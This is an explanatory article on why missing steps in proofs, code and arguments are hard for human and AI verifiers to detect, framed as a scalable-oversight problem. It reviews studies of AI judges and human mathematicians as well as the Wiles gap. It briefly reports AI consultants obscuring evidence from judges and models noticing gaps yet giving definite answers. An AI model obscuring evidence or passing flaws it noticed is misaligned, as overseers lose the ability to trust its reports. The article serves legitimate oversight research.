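# Finding missing steps in long derivations: a problem for overseeing AI

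## What is a missing step, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

A derivation is a chain of steps meant to show that a conclusion follows from stated premises. Mathematical proofs, worked solutions to exam problems, and arguments that a piece of code is correct are all derivations. A derivation can fail because something in it is false or because something it needs is missing. The general term for what is missing is a gap.

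A verifier is a person or AI model that decides whether a derivation is sound. A model in this role is also called an AI judge. AI safety researchers care about verifiers because of the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two usual definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to train AI models well with limited human oversight. Bowman and colleagues (2022) considered a harder case, in which the system may be better than its supervisors at most of the skills the task requires. The term now also covers proposed solutions, which are methods that let a weaker or slower overseer supervise an AI whose work it could not check unaided. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue before a weaker judge.

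Often no such method is in place, and a person just decides whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to an experimental setup called consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and a weaker judge asks it questions. When Michael and colleagues ran consultancies with human judges in 2023, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

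The volume of AI work has made this problem more pressing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts fell into 372 groups of results. Four days later Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted complete certificates in Lean, a language in which a program checks every inference, for 42% of the results. That left more than 200 for people to read. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which is normal at the frontier of mathematics. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release industrial pollution. Their paper is a polemic, but its main premise, that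 the supply of human attention is fixed, holds whatever the quality of the mathematics. AI-written code raises the same problem, and *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of such code and AI-written experiments.

### The square root of n

Here is a one-line proof of the kind that students hand in during a first course in analysis:

> The square root of n increases with n, therefore it tends to infinity.

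The conclusion is true. A sequence tends to infinity if, for any number M, it eventually gets above M and stays there. Because √n is increasing, it stays above M once it gets there, but the line doesn't show that it ever gets there, which requires the sequence to be unbounded. The missing step is that, for any positive M, √n is greater than M whenever n is greater than M².

The same reasoning gives a false conclusion if we replace √n with 1 − 1/n. This sequence also increases with n (0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on), but every term is below 1, and the sequence tends to 1 rather than infinity. The reasoning was therefore just as invalid for √n, even though the conclusion was true. A verifier who checks the original line by asking whether each claim is true will pass it, because √n does increase and does tend to infinity.

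The example can be varied to show three different faults. As it stands, the line has a missing step, which is an inference that a reader could supply from what is already given. Here, the definition of a square root is enough to get from n > M² to √n > M. If the line were instead about a sequence that the reader knew only to be increasing, the reader could not prove from that information that the sequence is unbounded. The line would then have a missing premise, which is an assumption or rule that the conclusion depends on but that nobody has stated or established. That premise might also be false, as it is for 1 − 1/n. If the author had written out "every increasing sequence tends to infinity", that would be a wrong statement, which a verifier could identify and refute.

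The distinction between a missing step and a wrong statement is a little blurry. "Therefore" is itself a claim, so a strict reader could say that the original line contains a wrong statement, because tending to infinity does not follow from increasing. People who grade proofs have to decide how to classify such cases.

### How graders and philosophers sort gaps

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had a language model write solutions to problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. The model then acted as verifier, listed the faults, and revised the solution until it either passed repeatedly or kept failing. The verifier was instructed to label each fault as a critical error or a justification gap. A critical error breaks the logical chain, either by a false claim such as 2 + 3 = 6 or a fallacy such as inferring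 A − C > B − D from A > B and C > D. A justification gap is a step whose conclusion may be right but whose support is incomplete or hand-wavy.

The label determines what the verifier does next. After a critical error, it checks nothing further that relies on the error. After a justification gap, it assumes that the step's conclusion is true and continues. This is sensible in the square root of n example, since the conclusion is true and one line can repair the gap. But when a premise is missing, the verifier has assumed what the author failed to establish, and all the later steps may look correct. The gap stays on the list of faults, and Huang and Yang reject solutions that keep showing major gaps, so the outcome depends heavily on telling major gaps from minor ones. Huang and Yang concede that minor gaps may not be well defined, because what looks like one is sometimes just a concise argument.

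Philosophers have come at the subject from the author's side. Don Fallis proposed three classes of gap in 2003, and Alan Baker sets them out in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics*:

- An inferential gap occurs when the sequence of propositions that the mathematician has in mind is not in fact a proof.
- An enthymematic gap occurs when the mathematician does not write down the whole of the sequence they have in mind.
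- An untraversed gap occurs when the mathematician has not tried to verify directly that each proposition follows from earlier ones by a basic inference, meaning one that the mathematical community accepts without further argument.

Hamami, in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, describes these as failures of evaluation, communication and performance respectively. Fallis was writing about intentional gaps, but only the last two kinds can be intentional, because an inferential gap is a mistake that its author does not know is there.

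Three students could hand in the same line about √n for different reasons. One believes that increasing sequences always tend to infinity (an inferential gap). Another worked out the argument with M² but thought it too obvious to write down (an enthymematic gap). The third never asked whether the step needed an argument (an untraversed gap). A grader can soon tell these apart by asking each student to fill in the step, but not from the paper alone. The classes are therefore useful for explaining how gaps get into proofs, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular gap is dangerous.

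Fallis argued that it is not unusual for a proof to have gaps that no mathematician has worked through, and that mathematicians sometimes accept such proofs anyway.

### Why every readable proof leaves something out

In a fully formal system, a gap is any line that does not follow from earlier lines and the axioms by an explicitly stated rule. Hamami points out that, by this standard, nearly every proof that mathematicians regard as complete is full of gaps, because almost nobody writes formal derivations. A verifier of ordinary mathematics therefore can't simply demand that a proof have no gaps.

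Counting a gap only where no formal derivation is possible would be too lenient. The prime number theorem has a formal derivation from the axioms, so a "proof" that stated the axioms and then, on the next line, the theorem would have no gaps. Baker gives a shorter example: "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes". This argument is valid in the sense that its conclusion cannot be false, but no one would accept it.

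Most mathematicians hold a view in between, which Hamami's *Mathematical Rigor and Proof* traces to Saunders Mac Lane and the French mathematicians who wrote as Bourbaki. On this view, a proof is a sketch detailed enough that turning it into a formal proof would be routine or, for Bourbaki, a tedious exercise of patience. But in his paper on proof gaps, Hamami observes that people who formalise existing proofs almost never find it routine.

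Full formal proofs are also far too long for people to read. The original 1963 proof that every finite group of odd order is solvable was 255 pages long, and the machine-checked version that Gonthier and colleagues described in 2013 was more than 150,000 lines long. Authors skip steps that readers can fill in so that readers can follow the rest, and referees say in interviews that they find many such gaps acceptable. Still, Greiffenhagen concludes from 95 interviews with editors of mathematics journals that checking whether an argument is a proof is surprisingly difficult.

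So the verifier has to find the gaps that matter among a much larger number that do not. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, sorted 656 papers from the preprint server arXiv, all from before August 2026, by the most serious problem that a search for counterexamples had found. In 27.9% of them, the author's intent was clear but the text, taken literally, had a gap. Another 30.49% had an error with a simple repair, and only 5.95% had a major flaw, one that meant reworking a central claim. For every paper with a major flaw, there were nearly five with nothing worse than a harmless literal gap. A verifier that reported all of these would be right nearly every time, but its readers would soon stop paying attention.

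### The same thing in code and in ordinary argument

A function that transfers money between two bank accounts might check that the sender's balance is at least as large as the amount, subtract the amount from the sender's account, and add it to the receiver's. Each line does what it should, but the function never checks that the amount is positive. If someone asks for a transfer of −100, the balance test passes, the sender gains 100 and the receiver loses 100.

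Whether this is dangerous depends on code that the reviewer may not be looking at. If all the code that calls the function rejects negative amounts first, the reviewer can establish that the function is safe, and the argument is only missing a step. If nothing else in the program rejects them, the argument is missing a premise, and anyone who can call the function can take other people's money. The function's text is the same in both cases, much as the three students' papers were.

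The textbook example from everyday reasoning is "Elvis is a man, so Elvis is mortal", which Grennan (1994) discusses in *Are "Gap-Fillers" Missing Premisses?* The unstated part is that all men are mortal. Logicians call such arguments enthymemes, the source of Fallis's adjective, and disagree about how they work. Grennan holds that the general claim supports something the speaker has already implied, that if Elvis is a man then he is mortal, rather than filling a gap between premise and conclusion. *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?* goes further and questions whether people leave premises unstated as often as is usually supposed, because a conclusion can follow from its premises without following by logic alone.

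This dispute makes less difference to a verifier than one might expect. Whether "all men are mortal" is a premise or a rule of inference, the argument relies on it, so someone should ask whether it is true unless the answer is obvious, as it is in the Elvis example. If the argument is "the supplier passed its security audit, so our customers' data are safe", someone should find out whether the audit covered customer data.

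### Detection rates and false-alarm rates

We can measure how well a verifier does by its detection rate, the share of flawed derivations it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of sound derivations it flags. The table gives invented figures for three verifiers that each read the same 1,000 derivations, 100 flawed and 900 sound.

| Verifier | Flawed ones flagged (of 100) | Sound ones flagged (of 900) | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
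|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 90 | 450 | 90% | 50% |
| Lenient | 60 | 45 | 60% | 5% |
| Flags everything | 100 | 900 | 100% | 100% |

The table includes the last row because a detection rate means little on its own, since a verifier can score 100% by rejecting every derivation. The strict verifier has a much higher detection rate than the lenient one, but only 90 of its 540 flags, one in six, fall on a flawed derivation. More than half of the lenient verifier's 105 flags are right, but it misses 40 flawed derivations. Which verifier is preferable depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do and how many people are available to check the flags.

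Gaps add a further complication because someone has to decide which derivations count as sound. Huang and Yang noticed that their verifier sometimes reported gaps that were only slightly beyond trivial and that mathematicians would not consider gaps. Such a report counts as a false alarm if the answer key follows mathematicians' usual practice, but as a detection if the key follows a literal reading of the instruction to justify every step rigorously.

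A verifier can also have a good detection rate without ever noticing what is missing. Suppose 80 of the 100 flawed derivations contain a wrong statement and the other 20 lack a premise. A verifier that catches every wrong statement but no missing premises has a detection rate of 80%.

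## Why is a missing step harder to find than a wrong one?

Researchers have offered three explanations. The first is that a gap leaves any reviewer, human or machine, with nothing on the page to question. The second is that readers fill gaps from what they already know. The third applies only to language models, whose attention mechanism has nothing to attend to where text is missing. Most of the evidence comes from tasks much simpler than proofs, such as word lists, logic puzzles and poems with lines removed.

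### A reviewer can only test what it can name

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a study of language models that write answer keys, which are lists of the answers a grader should accept. A key can include a bad answer or leave out a good one. Chen and colleagues argue that omissions are harder to rule out, even for a reviewer who can always tell whether a given answer belongs.

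Suppose the candidates are the numbers from 1 to 10 and the correct answers are the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7. The reviewer doesn't know that the rule is "prime", but can name any number and get a truthful yes or no. The answer key lists 2, 3 and 9. By asking about those three numbers, the reviewer learns that 9 is wrong. The reviewer then has time to ask about six of the seven numbers not on the key, asks about all except 7, and learns that 5 is missing. The correct set could now be {2, 3, 5} or {2, 3, 5, 7}. Both fit all nine answers, so the reviewer can't tell whether the corrected key is complete.

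One more question would settle this example. But if the candidates are all English words, or all the assumptions a proof might rest on, the reviewer will never get through them. In general, a reviewer with fewer questions than there are candidates outside the key cannot certify that nothing is missing without an independent guarantee of coverage. Knowing the number of correct answers would help a little. A reviewer who knew there were four would realise that {2, 3, 5} was incomplete, but would still have to find the 7.

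Chen and colleagues limit what they conclude from this. A reviewer who cannot rule out omissions may still notice one, as the reviewer above noticed the 5, and how often that happens has to be measured.

One experiment measured this using 240 word meanings from WordNet, a lexical database, with its lists of synonyms as answer keys. Models had to repair keys that had either two wrong words added or two right words deleted. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, caught 71% of the additions but only 10% of the omissions. The 14-billion version caught 86% and 15%. The 72-billion version found 38% of the omissions, but largely by adding words everywhere, including an average of more than five unneeded words to each key that had no errors.

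The ratio of six or seven probably overstates the difference, because the two smaller models must have removed some of the planted additions by luck. They also struck out about two good words from each sound key, and these keys had only three to eight words.

In a second experiment, GPT-5.1 reviewed answer keys for 114 lists of 15 words. Each list had a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter", so finding an omission required only scanning the list. GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted additions and 64% of the planted omissions. But it also removed something from 64% of the keys with no planted error and added something to 54% of them. Subtracting the false removals from the first catch rate and the false additions from the second leaves about 30 percentage points for additions and 9 for omissions, and the 95% interval for omissions includes zero. On the WordNet keys, the net figure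 for omissions was −27 points. It can be negative because a hit requires the exact missing word, while any addition to an error-free key counts as a false alarm.

Chen and colleagues trace the problem to a more general weakness. A reviewer has to produce the missing item to repair an omission, and models were worse at producing complete sets than at judging candidates. On the 15-word lists, the largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged words one at a time and 0.48 when it listed all the words that fit the rule. (F1 penalises both omissions and wrong inclusions, and 1 is perfect.) The models could still state the rule accurately. When the three smaller versions wrote it as a short program instead of listing words, the program's output scored about 0.98 or higher.

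These models answered without reasoning first. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.1's listing score rose from 0.67 to 0.98, almost level with its judging score. Reasoning helped less reliably when there was no ready-made rule to apply. When models had to write tests for a program from its description, reasoning narrowed the gap between judging and writing for Claude Opus 4.8 but did not help GPT-5.1. Chen and colleagues tried reasoning on these writing tasks but not on reviewing, so a reasoning reviewer might score considerably higher than 0.09.

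Bad keys can also harm other models trained on them. Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, rewarding it for answers that matched a key written by another model, and compared it with a copy trained on a reference key. The model trained on the model-written key scored 1.9 percentage points lower on an arithmetic task and 18.5 points lower on synonyms, and it did worse in all six pairs of runs on each task. The synonym test may have favored the reference copy, since it used the same WordNet lists that had rewarded that copy in training. The synonym result is also weak evidence about omissions in particular, because only about 12% of the trained model's correct synonyms went unrewarded, whereas about a quarter of the answers that the key rewarded at the start of training were wrong. Chen and colleagues had predicted that training would suppress the correct answers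 missing from the key, but it didn't.

### Readers supply the missing rule themselves

A reader may fill in a missing step without noticing that the author left it out. For example, a reader who sees "√n increases, therefore it tends to infinity" may already know that √n passes any number M once n is above M², and supply that fact without noticing its absence from the proof. Ordinary proofs depend on this habit, but it is a problem in verification because the person or model checking the argument ends up completing it.

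AI judges can also fill in missing steps. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, built 900 logic puzzles in everyday language, each with a known set of valid proofs. To grade a model's proof, they use a language model to translate each step into formal logic, and the theorem prover Prover9 then checks whether the step follows from the premises it cites. In one puzzle, Rule 5 was that "operational" and "dispensers" together imply "controlled". The model QwQ-32B inferred "controlled" from the other two without citing the rule. Prover9 rejected the step, but the AI judges accepted it. Wu and colleagues call this tendency in the judges a gap-filling bias.

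The paper describes the bias as systematic but works through only one case, and it is a mild one. Rule 5 was among the puzzle's premises, so the proof was missing a step rather than a premise, and the conclusion did follow. A lenient human grader might have passed it too. It would be worrying if a judge supplied Rule 5 when the puzzle didn't include it, but this example doesn't show whether the judges would have.

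AI judges sometimes make the opposite mistake and reject a valid step. In the same puzzle, a proof established that one of two things was true and that each ruled out infection, then concluded in a single step that there was no infection. Prover9 confirmed that this step was valid, but DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which Wu and colleagues used as a judge, rejected it. AI judges with access to reference solutions agreed with human graders on 77% to 87% of steps, while translation plus Prover9 agreed on about 98% to 99%. Those figures don't separate steps judged too generously from steps judged too strictly, so they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from judges filling gaps.

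A judge may notice a gap in an argument and pass it anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) describes models that recognise that a question lacks necessary information but still give a definite answer. If judges of derivations do the same, they noticed some of the gaps they failed to report, and we can't tell which ones from the verdict alone.

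### Attention may have nothing to fix on

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw information from other positions that seem relevant. A deleted line has no position, so the model cannot attend to it. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) proposed this in *AbsenceBench* as a reason models overlook omissions.

AbsenceBench tested 14 models by giving them an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. The two versions together averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments). A simple program could solve every task by comparing the versions, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, averaged an F1 score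 of only 71 out of 100. No model scored above 40 on pull requests.

For comparison, Fu and colleagues inserted lines about Harry Potter into the documents at the same rate and asked three of the models to find them. They also repeated the deletion task with a "missing line" mark wherever they had removed something.

| Model and document | Inserted lines | Deleted lines | Deleted lines, marked |
|---|---|---|---|
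| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, poems | 99.5 | 73.5 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, poems | 99.5 | 30.2 | 50.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, poems | 99.5 | 32.8 | 60.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, pull requests | 97.1 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, pull requests | 92.1 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, pull requests | 86.2 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

The difference between insertions and deletions is huge, but the comparison is not entirely fair, since a model could spot a line about Harry Potter in a pull request without looking at the original. Chen and colleagues planted additions that better matched their omissions, because the additions used words related to the right answers.

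The marks helped every model, as the attention explanation predicts. However, a mark also shows where to look and how many lines are gone, which would help a person too. Scores on marked pull requests were still below 65. Attention may well be part of the problem, but this experiment can't separate it from the ordinary difficulty of comparing two long documents. The marks aren't a remedy either. As *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) points out, a reviewer who knew where to put them would already have found the gaps.

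Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single missing premise in a long proof may be especially hard to find. Fu and colleagues suggest that with many deletions a model can sometimes recite several missing lines in a row, whereas scattered deletions keep interrupting it. Reasoning helped only modestly, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average from 66.9 to 69.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 63.6 to 71.2. The reasoning was often several times as long as the document, perhaps because the models were copying out the document to find what was missing.

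All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable. In June 2026, the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still listed only the original 14 models, so there is no direct measure of how much of the weakness remains. *One note in three* (2026) reports a similar asymmetry in AI judges of clinical notes, which were close to chance at detecting missing facts but reliable at detecting added or altered ones.

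Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a model can find missing steps in a proof. Fu and colleagues supplied the original document for comparison, whereas a verifier has no complete version of the proof. They also deleted lines of text rather than steps of reasoning, and they acknowledge that a model could learn to detect missing lines without being able to detect missing steps.

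### When a counterexample can expose the gap

The verifier's job is in one way easier than that of the reviewer with an answer key, because a single case in which the premises hold and the conclusion fails is enough to refute a derivation. The verifier can use such a counterexample to show that there is a gap, and other people can check it, even if nobody has worked out which premise is missing.

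The sequence 1 − 1/n is a counterexample to the argument "this sequence increases, therefore it tends to infinity". A verifier can come up with it without having thought about boundedness. Its terms never reach 1, which is a good clue that the argument needs a premise that the sequence is unbounded. With an answer key, by contrast, the reviewer had to come up with the missing item itself.

Chen and colleagues used a witness in much the same way to filter program tests that models had written. Before filtering, the tests rejected most correct programs, mainly because the models had invented requirements or got the expected results wrong. Chen and colleagues discarded any set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct. This cut the rate of wrongful rejections from between 58% and 92% to 5% or less, without anyone having to list all the correct programs. However, only 5% to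 39% of the sets survived, and a verifier needs a correct program to begin with.

A witness exists when the hidden rule is false. When a step is true but unproved, there may be no witness to find. Consider this line:

> The product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 2 and by 3, so it is divisible by 6.

Suppose a proof says that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is divisible by 2 and by 3, and is therefore divisible by 6. The conclusion follows because 2 and 3 have no common factor, so no three consecutive numbers will refute it, but the proof leaves out that reason. The author may have relied on the rule that any number divisible by a and by b is divisible by ab, which is false, since 12 is divisible by 4 and by 6 but not by 24. Or the author may have meant the rule to cover only numbers with no common factor, in which case it is true. The written line is the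 same in both cases. A verifier who offers 12 as a counterexample may be refuting a rule the author never used, but the example is still a good reason to ask which rule the author meant.

Whether something counts as a witness also depends on what the verifier assumes. In the puzzle from Wu and colleagues, "operational", "dispensers" and "controlled" can each be true or false. If the verifier uses only the two premises that QwQ-32B cited, the combination in which "operational" and "dispensers" are true and "controlled" is false is a witness. Adding Rule 5 to the premises excludes that combination and leaves no counterexample. Similarly, a transfer of −100 is a witness for the bank-transfer function only if some other part of the program can request it.

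A program can settle a puzzle with three statements by trying every combination of true and false. With k statements there are 2ᵏ combinations, so the work grows quickly, but the search ends. In most of mathematics there are infinitely many cases to try, and a verifier who has found no counterexample can't tell whether none exists or the search was too short.

Two claims about sums of powers show how little the verifier may have to go on. Euler conjectured in 1769 that, among other things, no fifth power is the sum of four positive fifth powers. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no fifth power is the sum of two. In 1960, a proof that relied on either claim without proving it would have had the same kind of gap, and neither claim had a known counterexample. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to find that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone can check this with pencil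 and paper, but mathematicians had gone nearly two centuries without finding it. The claim about two fifth powers has no counterexample, but no search, however long, could have shown that. It took a proof, which had existed since the 1820s, so the verifier in 1960 could have filled that gap by looking it up.

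## How often do people notice missing steps?

Mathematics educators have spent more than twenty years studying how people check proofs, and they have found that students do it badly. Weber's *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* describes an experiment in which Annie and John Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n. Only one was valid. At first the students did no better than chance at telling which arguments were proofs, but they improved once the interview questions made them think again about the arguments.

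To judge a step, a reader has to know what rule the author used to get from one line to the next. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin called this rule a warrant, and authors often leave it unstated. In the one-line proof about √n, the warrant is that every increasing sequence tends to infinity. Inglis and Alcock, in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, divide the reader's task into three parts: realising that a step needs a warrant, working out which one the author had in mind, and deciding whether it is valid.

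In 2005 Alcock and Weber gave 13 undergraduate mathematics majors a flawed proof from real analysis, the same subject as the √n example. Six students rejected it, but Weber reports that only two did so for legitimate mathematical reasons. The detection rate was therefore 46% if we count every rejection, but 15% if we count only the students who found a real fault. The other four were right by luck, and might have rejected a sound proof for equally bad reasons. Since all 13 judged a flawed proof, we can't calculate a false-alarm rate.

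Inglis and Alcock recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year students and 12 research mathematicians as they judged six short proofs, including the Seldens' four. Both groups spent about six minutes in total looking at formulae, which was 55% of the students' time but 45% of the mathematicians', because the mathematicians spent longer on the words in between, which mostly carry the logic. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between consecutive lines more often, as a reader would when trying to work out an unstated reason why one line follows from another.

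### What mathematicians do with an unexplained step

Even experts don't check every step by proving it. Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud while they judged the Seldens' four arguments and up to four harder ones, all in number theory. Together, the mathematicians had 225 occasions to check a claim against what came before it.

| What the mathematician did | Occasions |
|---|---|
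| Accepted the claim at once, without comment | 122 |
| Accepted it after an informal argument | 33 |
| Accepted it after trying examples | 19 |
| Accepted it after constructing a sub-proof | 15 |
| Accepted it for some other reason | 10 |
| Rejected it | 20 |
| Could not decide | 6 |

The mathematicians constructed a sub-proof, a small proof of the step itself, on only 7% of these occasions. They more often tried examples. One of the harder proofs relies on the fact that a number that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 can't be a perfect square. One mathematician proved this by squaring 2k + 1 to get 4(k² + k) + 1, which shows that odd squares always leave a remainder of 1. Another squared 5, 6, 7 and 8, got remainders of 1, 0, 1 and 0, then tried 24 and was satisfied.

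In two cases, a mathematician accepted a general claim after checking only one example. One claim was that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even. The mathematician tried only a = 2, which gives 10.

That claim is true, but the same method could lead a reader to accept a false one. Weber deliberately made one of the harder proofs invalid. It relies on the claim that any number leaving remainder 1 on division by 4 has a prime factor that also leaves remainder 1. This holds for 5, 13 and 17, and a reader who tried only those would accept the proof. But 9 = 3 × 3 and 21 = 3 × 7 are counterexamples. All eight mathematicians rejected this proof, and Weber thinks they knew from their understanding of number theory when examples were a safe guide and which ones to try. They could also read the false claim in the proof, which they could not have done if the author had left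 it unstated.

The mathematicians had limited time and none specialised in number theory. Four of them noticed that one step in a proof about odd perfect numbers needed support, but could not tell within a few minutes whether that support existed. Three of the four gave no verdict, and the other called the proof "probably valid".

### When experts see a gap and disagree about it

One of the Seldens' four arguments is essentially that n² = 3x, so n · n = 3x, so 3 divides n. The last step needs the theorem that a prime that divides a product must divide one of the factors. The theorem would be false without the word "prime", since 4 divides 6 · 6 but not 6. All eight of Weber's mathematicians noticed the missing theorem and knew what it was. Even so, five called the proof invalid, two called it valid and one would not decide.

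The mathematicians disagreed because Weber had told them that a student in an introductory proof course wrote the argument, and they didn't know what the class had already covered. If the class had proved the theorem, the student had only skipped a step; otherwise, the proof was missing a premise. One mathematician rejected the proof, reasoning that it would be silly to set this exercise to students who already knew the theorem.

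All eight of these mathematicians saw the gap, but only five rejected the proof, so counting verdicts alone would put their detection rate at five in eight. Six of the students in 2005 rejected the proof, but only two had found a real fault. A study that records only "valid" or "invalid" can therefore underestimate how well experts find gaps and overestimate how well novices do.

The mathematicians in the eye-tracking study reliably rejected the three proofs that had clear mistakes. They disagreed about the other three, and split six to six on one that used properties of the number e. One of them thought this proof was probably valid but worried about assumptions "hidden under the hood". Another could not tell how the author defined the exponential function and the logarithm, and so could not tell which facts the proof could assume.

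Inglis and Alcock suggest that either some mathematicians missed problems that others saw, or the mathematicians had different standards for what an author may leave out. A larger study offers some support for both explanations. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians about a single calculus argument and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted the argument more often than pure mathematicians did, which suggests different standards. But the people who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it, as we would expect if they had found a specific fault and some of the others had failed to find one.

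Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the typical arguments, which used standard methods, were valid, but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one. This agreement is reassuring about false alarms, but it is little evidence of how often mathematicians catch gaps.

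A reader's tolerance for gaps also depends on who they think wrote the proof. Davies, Miller and Infante (2021), in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, removed small pieces from three short proofs, such as the definition of a new variable. They showed the shortened proofs to nine mathematicians, first as a colleague's lecture material and then as a student's work. Most of the mathematicians accepted the colleague's proofs but were more critical of the same text from a student. One said she had read the colleague's version assuming it would be correct. The student's version always came second, and for two of the three proofs the mathematicians saw it beside a complete version, so some of the extra criticism may have come from reading the proof again.

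Weber found a similar pattern when he interviewed eight mathematicians. Four said they were more inclined to assume a dubious claim was wrong if a student had written it, and would work harder to find a justification if a colleague had. This is reasonable when the colleague is usually right, but it means readers work hardest to fill gaps in proofs by the authors they trust most.

Asking people to check a proof may not much change how they read it. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) compared readers' eye movements when they were asked to judge a proof and when they were asked to understand it, and found negligible differences.

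### What referees look for

Journal referees usually have far more time to check a paper than these experiments allowed. Greiffenhagen (2024), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, reports that a paper often has only one referee, who typically does not read it line by line. Referees often know which parts of an argument need detailed checking, and they also look closely at anything suspicious. Greiffenhagen also summarises Andersen's interviews with seven mathematicians. As referees, they compared a paper's results with what they already knew, and typically checked in detail only the results that looked surprising or suspicious.

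This is a sensible way to spend limited time, but a missing premise may not look suspicious. If a routine passage omits a premise and the result is what the referee expected, nothing prompts the referee to look closer.

Referees rarely find straightforward mistakes, according to Greiffenhagen's interviewees. More often they reach a passage they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap. The author usually can, but occasionally withdraws the paper after trying. The referee doesn't need to know what is missing, or even whether the gap is serious, because the author's attempt to fill it often settles both questions. But this only works if the referee is willing to admit to being lost, and a referee who assumes that a well-known author must have had a reason will not ask.

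These are referees' own accounts, which may differ from what they actually do. Seven of Weber's eight mathematicians appeared to start with a proof's overall structure, and several said they first read through the whole proof to get the general idea. Inglis and Alcock found no sign of such a read-through. On average, their mathematicians were halfway through their reading time when they first looked at a proof's last line. In a survey of 13 editors that Greiffenhagen cites, only half expected referees to check every detail of a proof.

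Nobody can calculate what fraction of gaps referees find, because nobody knows how many remain in published papers. Most of Greiffenhagen's interviewees accepted that referees will miss some mistakes, but believed that other mathematicians would eventually find the ones in important papers.

### The gap in Wiles's proof

In June 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no cube is the sum of two positive cubes, and that the same holds for every higher power. He had worked on it for seven years, mostly in secret, but early in 1993 he had asked Nick Katz, a Princeton colleague, to help him look for subtle errors. Wiles took Katz through a crucial part of the argument in a series of lectures, and Katz found nothing wrong.

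Katz then became one of the referees. He and Luc Illusie went through part of the manuscript and asked Wiles to explain any step they could not follow. Greiffenhagen, citing Simon Singh's history of the proof, says that two referees spent a whole summer on this work and emailed Wiles questions every day. In August, one of these questions led to a problem that Wiles could not resolve. The proof needed an upper limit on the size of a mathematical object called a Selmer group, and the construction meant to provide that limit was incomplete. In December, Wiles publicly acknowledged that this calculation was unfinished. In September 1994, working with his former student Richard Taylor, he found a way to complete the proof using a different method.

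Katz had therefore missed the gap as a listener but helped to find it as a referee. Someone at a lecture can't question every unclear point without losing track of the argument, while a referee can spend weeks on a single line and keep asking until the answer is satisfactory.

The limit that Wiles needed turned out to be correct, so under Huang and Yang's definitions the flaw in his proof was a justification gap rather than a critical error. Their verifier would have assumed the limit and checked the rest of the proof. But this label doesn't indicate how hard a gap is to repair. Wiles took more than a year to fill this one, and in the autumn of 1993 nobody knew whether anyone could.

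Few proofs get this much attention. The theorem was famous, the referees were leading experts, and the author answered their questions. Most of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026 are unlikely to get a reader who asks questions every day for a summer.

### How people read an AI model's reasoning

The largest experiment on people used moral judgments instead of mathematics. For *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) recruited 800 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person saw one picture with a short description of a situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning about whether the behavior in it was acceptable, and the model's verdict. They then said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust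 the system to make similar judgments.

Park and colleagues left some pieces of reasoning intact and inserted one flaw into each of the others. To make an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict relied on and edited the surrounding text so that it still read smoothly. To make a contradiction, they rewrote a sentence so that it conflicted with an earlier one. The third kind of flaw was an invented detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

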